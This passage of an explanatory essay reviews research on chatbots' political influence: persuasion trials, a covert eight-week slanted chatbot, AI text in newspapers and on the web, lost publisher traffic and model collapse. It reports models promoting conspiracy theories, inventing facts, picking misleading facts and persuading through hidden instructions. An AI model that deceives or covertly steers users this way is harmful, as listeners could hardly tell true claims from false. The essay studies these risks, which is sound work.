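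OpenAI's standard safeguards on GPT-4o made little difference. Adding an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the promotional effect by about two-thirds and left debunking nearly as strong. With this instruction, GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory at all in 15% of the conversations. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, usually ignored the instruction to promote a theory and argued against it, even though the researchers had allowed it to invent evidence. Belief fell by 14 points among the people who talked to it. A developer's choices therefore affect a good deal whether its chatbot will mislead on request.

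Even when GPT-4o had to make only accurate claims, its conversations raised belief by 4.6 points, because it could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context.

Some results favour the truth. In the first study, belief changed by 40 points or more in 16% of the debunking group, compared with 7% of the promotion group. After a second conversation, in which the model corrected the false claims from the first, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

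The last of the four studies also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. The proportion who would publish a post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a debunking conversation. After a promotional conversation, it rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model. People seem to be more careful about what they would say in public than about what they privately find plausible. Nobody actually published the posts, though.

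### More persuasive and less accurate

Most political disagreements are about policies rather than conspiracy theories. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers also had a model with web search grade the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its grades agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

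The models' claims were accurate 81% of the time, but several changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Picking the reply that a reward model rates most persuasive (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
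| Training on examples of persuasive conversations (open models) | No clear change | +4.9 points |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to invent facts, instead of only to give many facts | No clear change | −2.5 points |

The last row suggests that the falsehoods did not themselves persuade people. The most effective of the eight strategies tested was giving many facts and pieces of evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o used the fact-heavy strategy, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. A model that has to produce many facts quickly may run out of accurate ones. If so, a developer could make a model persuasive and accurate, but would have to aim for both.

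The first row matters most for ordinary chatbots. OpenAI is not publicly known to have tried to make GPT-4o better at political persuasion between August and March, but its general post-training may have done so anyway.

In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared models with people, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The advantage seems to come from how much the models write. A model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

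Listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the other side had lied or made things up. So we can't expect users of a persuasive chatbot to catch its mistakes during the conversation.

The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. This was a much steeper decline than Costello and colleagues found for conspiracy beliefs after two months. The longer wait may explain some of the difference. Another reason may be that people hear new arguments about tax or immigration much more often than new arguments that the moon landing was faked.

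### Learning about politics from a chatbot

Researchers recruited the participants in all these conversations and told the model which side to argue. People who ask a chatbot about a policy usually just want information.

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in the UK rate true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

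Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less. In the researchers' statistical model, the effect of doing research was 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. This rules out that chatbots left people misinformed where search would have informed them. The gain from a chatbot could still be anywhere from about a third smaller than the gain from search to about half again as large. The chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner.

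Doing research also made people's opinions somewhat more progressive, equally in both groups, so any left-wing lean in the chatbots had no detectable effect beyond that of an ordinary search.

In a second trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter the user's opinions. Neither instruction changed the results, which seems to conflict with the persuasion experiments. This may be because the persuasive model argued for a side chosen at random, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the average.

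Other studies support the same conclusion. *AI chatbots and political learning*, by Taylor and Richey, reports two experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety in which people learned about as much from ChatGPT as from Google. For *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that could consult the official voter guide to California's November 2024 referendums. Voters who used it answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident than voters who read a digital version of the guide.

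BallotBot had an excellent source to work from, so its results are little evidence of how chatbots perform on subjects that no official guide covers. The British trial is also dated. Its chatbots were not the newest kind, which search the web, and many search pages now have an AI summary at the top, so the distinction between chatbots and search engines is less clear.

### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

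A single research session also can't show how using a slanted chatbot for months affects people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to testing this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot using models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, and 3,160 registered voters from three US states used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it.

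For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Two other groups used the normal version. At the end, people in one of those two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

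Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 1 percentage point of support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. One open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points on the same proposal.

The hidden version rarely had a chance to argue. Only 60% of its users had even one conversation that mentioned a basic income, and the researchers got that far only by adding economic news and suggested topics to the home page. If the instructions affected nobody else, the average effect on the users who did see a mention was:

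0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

That is still less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A company that tried to change minds secretly would apparently achieve little on a subject its users seldom raise.

A smaller test in the same project is less reassuring. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had hidden instructions to present social media favourably to half of them, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. This test more closely resembles someone asking a slanted chatbot about a contested topic, because the user has already brought up the subject.

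How often people do so is hard to establish. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that most political use of chatbots is practical. Looking for information, writing and processing documents make up 89.5% of what users ask for in political conversations, and many of those requests concern subjects such as taxes, courts and state services. A chatbot's lean on abortion would seldom affect its help with a benefits form, but it could give the user an out-of-date rule.

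### Whether demand limits misinformation

The field experiment fits an older argument by sceptics. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier reply to the fear that AI will increase the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation. On quantity, they argue that demand limits how much misinformation people read. The web already holds far more falsehoods than anyone could read, and most people see few of them because they don't look for them. A small minority reads a great deal of misinformation, mainly because it suits what they already think. Doubling the supply with AI wouldn't give that minority more time to read or make everyone else more interested.

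According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper, more polished text may seem less authentic, which is a drawback for someone posing as an ordinary citizen. The sceptics' doubts about personalisation have held up well. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, giving the model information about the user added only 0.43 points on average. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay later made a similar case about voting and considered human politicians and campaigners a greater worry than AI systems.

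The argument about demand, like the one about personalisation, applies better to unsolicited posts than to answers people have asked for. A parent who asks a chatbot whether a new vaccine is safe wants the truth but may get a false answer. The harm from such answers depends on how many people ask, how often the answer is wrong, and how many believe it.

Supply also matters more in a data void. There, a chatbot may quote a propaganda site to people who never went looking for propaganda.

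### Expert consensus and shared mistakes

Some writers, including the philosopher Dan Williams, go further than the sceptics and expect chatbots to improve public opinion. They argue that chatbots move opinion towards expert consensus, whereas social media moved it away. On social media, anyone can reach a large audience, and attention tends to go to whatever is surprising or infuriating. A chatbot gives everyone much the same answer, and that answer usually resembles what a textbook or a public health agency would say.

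On settled questions of fact, the evidence supports much of this. Most of the models Timoneda tested kept to the scientific consensus on climate change even when the user was a strong sceptic, and people change their minds when a chatbot shows them good evidence. But the British trial found that chatbots informed people only about as well as search engines. Any gain would have to come from people asking a chatbot instead of scrolling a feed, and none of these experiments compared the two.

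Experts can also be wrong, and they have no special authority over values. A chatbot that presented the usual opinion of educated professionals about immigration as a research finding would pull users towards a political position. Users who notice this may also stop trusting what it tells them about vaccines.

Another reply is that when people rely on a small number of systems, a single error can mislead many of them at once. Suppose a hundred columnists each have an independent 5% chance of getting a figure wrong. On average five will publish the mistake, and their readers can find the right figure in the other columns. Now suppose everyone instead asks one chatbot, which also has a 5% chance of being wrong and gives everybody the same answer. The average amount of error is the same, but one time in twenty everyone is wrong together, and there are no conflicting answers to alert them to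 the problem.

The situation is between these extremes. People use several chatbots, which sometimes disagree, and most people still get news elsewhere. But models from different companies have a lot in common. In the essays that Kim and colleagues collected, five leading models mostly made the same main arguments. People could become less likely to come across an unpopular but correct argument, even if no chatbot ever stated a falsehood.

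Concentration also gives each developer a lot of influence. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That was easy to spot because the claim was unrelated to the conversations. A change in how a chatbot answers questions about South Africa would be much harder to notice.

### AI-written text in newspapers and on the web

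Language models can also affect people who never read AI answers, because journalists and website owners use the same models to write. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. A detection program flagged about 9% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was higher at small local papers and in articles on subjects such as weather and technology.

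The researchers also examined 45,000 opinion pieces from the New York Times, The Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. These were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI-generated text as news articles in the same papers, and many of the flagged pieces carried the names of prominent public figures. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, 96.5% of authors did not disclose using AI.

Flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain hallucinated claims, meaning claims the model had made up. AI may not have caused all the extra errors, because small papers use AI more and probably have fewer editors to check any article. Still, the finding casts some doubt on the idea that developers can protect a model by training it on newspapers, since earlier models wrote some of the articles, including some opinion pieces.

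The proportion is larger on the wider web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl releases between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages in the latest release contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

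Detection programs make mistakes, so the researchers could not simply count the flagged pages. If a program catches a share s of AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, and the true share of AI pages is p, then the share it flags is:

flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose s is 80% and f is 5%. If the true share were 24%, the program would flag 23% of pages, because the two kinds of mistake would nearly cancel out. If the true share were zero, it would still flag 5%. Visokay and colleagues estimated f from pages that predate modern chatbots and s from texts of known origin, and they allowed both to vary, for example by language. Their method is more elaborate than this formula but corrects for the same mistakes.

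AI text is less common on the sites that other sites link to most. It appears on 11.6% of pages in the most-linked group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union, and on 27.5% in the least-linked group, which consists largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two least-linked groups account for 79% of the growth in AI text, but they also hold 70% of the pages, so the growth isn't confined to little-known sites.

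The total overstates the threat to public knowledge. It counts pages that a person wrote and a model only tidied up, as well as pages that have nothing to do with politics, such as a dog-walking service's home page. Growth in the AI share of new material may also have slowed. Visokay and colleagues cite work by the firm Graphite in which the AI share of newly published English articles rose sharply, then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. This is consistent with a rising total, because a steady flow of new AI articles keeps raising the AI share of all pages on the web.

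Quality filters for training data tend to favour a Wikipedia-like style, so fluent AI text may pass more easily than clumsy human text. Nobody has measured how much of the 24% passes these filters and enters training corpora.

### Fewer visits to publishers

Publishers may lose readers even when an AI answer is correct, and perhaps lose more of them, because a reader with a good answer has less reason to click. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

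The summaries may not have caused the whole gap Pew found, because Google tends to show them for questions, which may need fewer clicks than searches for a shop or a website. Later figures show a larger loss for news sites. Google searches sent publishers about a third fewer visitors in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to data from the analytics firm Chartbeat in the Reuters Institute's forecast for 2026. Media executives in the institute's survey expected to lose more than 40% of their search traffic within three years.

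A rough calculation suggests that summaries were only part of the reason. About 18% of the searches in Pew's data produced one. If the summaries caused all of the difference in clicks, they would have reduced the total by:

0.18 × (15 − 8) / 15 ≈ 8%

Summaries alone could explain a fall of a third only if they had become about four times as common by November. Otherwise, other changes must have contributed. Some people had moved from search engines to chatbots altogether, and Google often changes how it ranks sites.

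Google shows few summaries for breaking news, so the loss will probably fall first on explainers, health pages and product reviews. Those pages often help pay for a newspaper's reporting. A large paper can replace some of the income with subscriptions or licence fees, but a small local paper has less to sell.

None of these figures shows how many journalists lost their jobs or how many council meetings went uncovered, and newspapers were shrinking long before chatbots existed. But if AI does reduce the amount of reporting, its own answers will get worse. A town without a newspaper is a data void for most questions about its council, so a chatbot asked about a planning dispute there may find only the developer's press release and an angry Facebook page.

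### Model collapse

If models write more of the web and reporters write less, future models will train increasingly on the output of earlier ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues warned in 2024 that this could damage the newer models. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines model collapse as the gradual decline in performance when models train repeatedly on their own output, and attributes it mainly to models progressively losing information about the real data.

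A small example shows how the loss happens. Suppose that a corpus contains 100 articles on a subject, and one of them makes an unusual argument. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new articles, each with a 1% chance of making that argument. The chance that none of them does is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the next model trains only on the new articles, it cannot recover an argument that is missing from them. An argument that survives the first round can still disappear in a later one, so the chance that it has gone rises to 53% after two rounds and more than 80% after ten. Arguments that only a few people make can therefore disappear by chance alone, even if no model makes a mistake or is biased toward the common view.

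The outcome changes if developers keep the original articles and add the new ones to them. The unusual article then stays in the corpus, so later models can still learn from it. The common arguments also drift less. Let p be an argument's true share and n the number of articles in each batch. One round of random sampling gives the share a variance, a measure of how far it tends to stray, of:

v = p(1 − p) / n

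When each batch replaces the last, the variance after t rounds is roughly t × v, and it keeps growing for many rounds. When the batches accumulate, the first new one makes up half of the corpus, the second a third, the third a quarter, and so on. Each therefore has less influence than the one before, and the total variance stays below:

v × (1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + …) ≈ 0.65v

If an argument's true share is 1% and each batch contains 100 articles, its measured share typically drifts by about 3 percentage points after ten rounds when each new batch replaces the earlier ones, and by about 0.7 points when new batches are added to them.

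*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports the same contrast in experiments with real models. Collapse no longer occurred when models were trained on real and synthetic data that accumulated over time. The paper concludes that the danger "may not be as dire as had been portrayed". The web is much closer to accumulation than to replacement, since Common Crawl keeps its old releases and people still write most pages.

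Training on synthetic data can do harm even when the model doesn't collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites research in which a model trained on accumulated synthetic data performed worse than one trained on real data alone. Synthetic data can also dilute unusual arguments. In the example above, if none of the new articles repeats the unusual argument, its share falls from one article in 100 to one in 1,100 after ten rounds. Developers can limit this by giving more weight to human writing, if they can still identify it.

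An archive of every newspaper article up to 2026 will protect models' information about the past, but they won't have a record of how a town council voted in 2027 unless somebody attends the meeting and writes about it.
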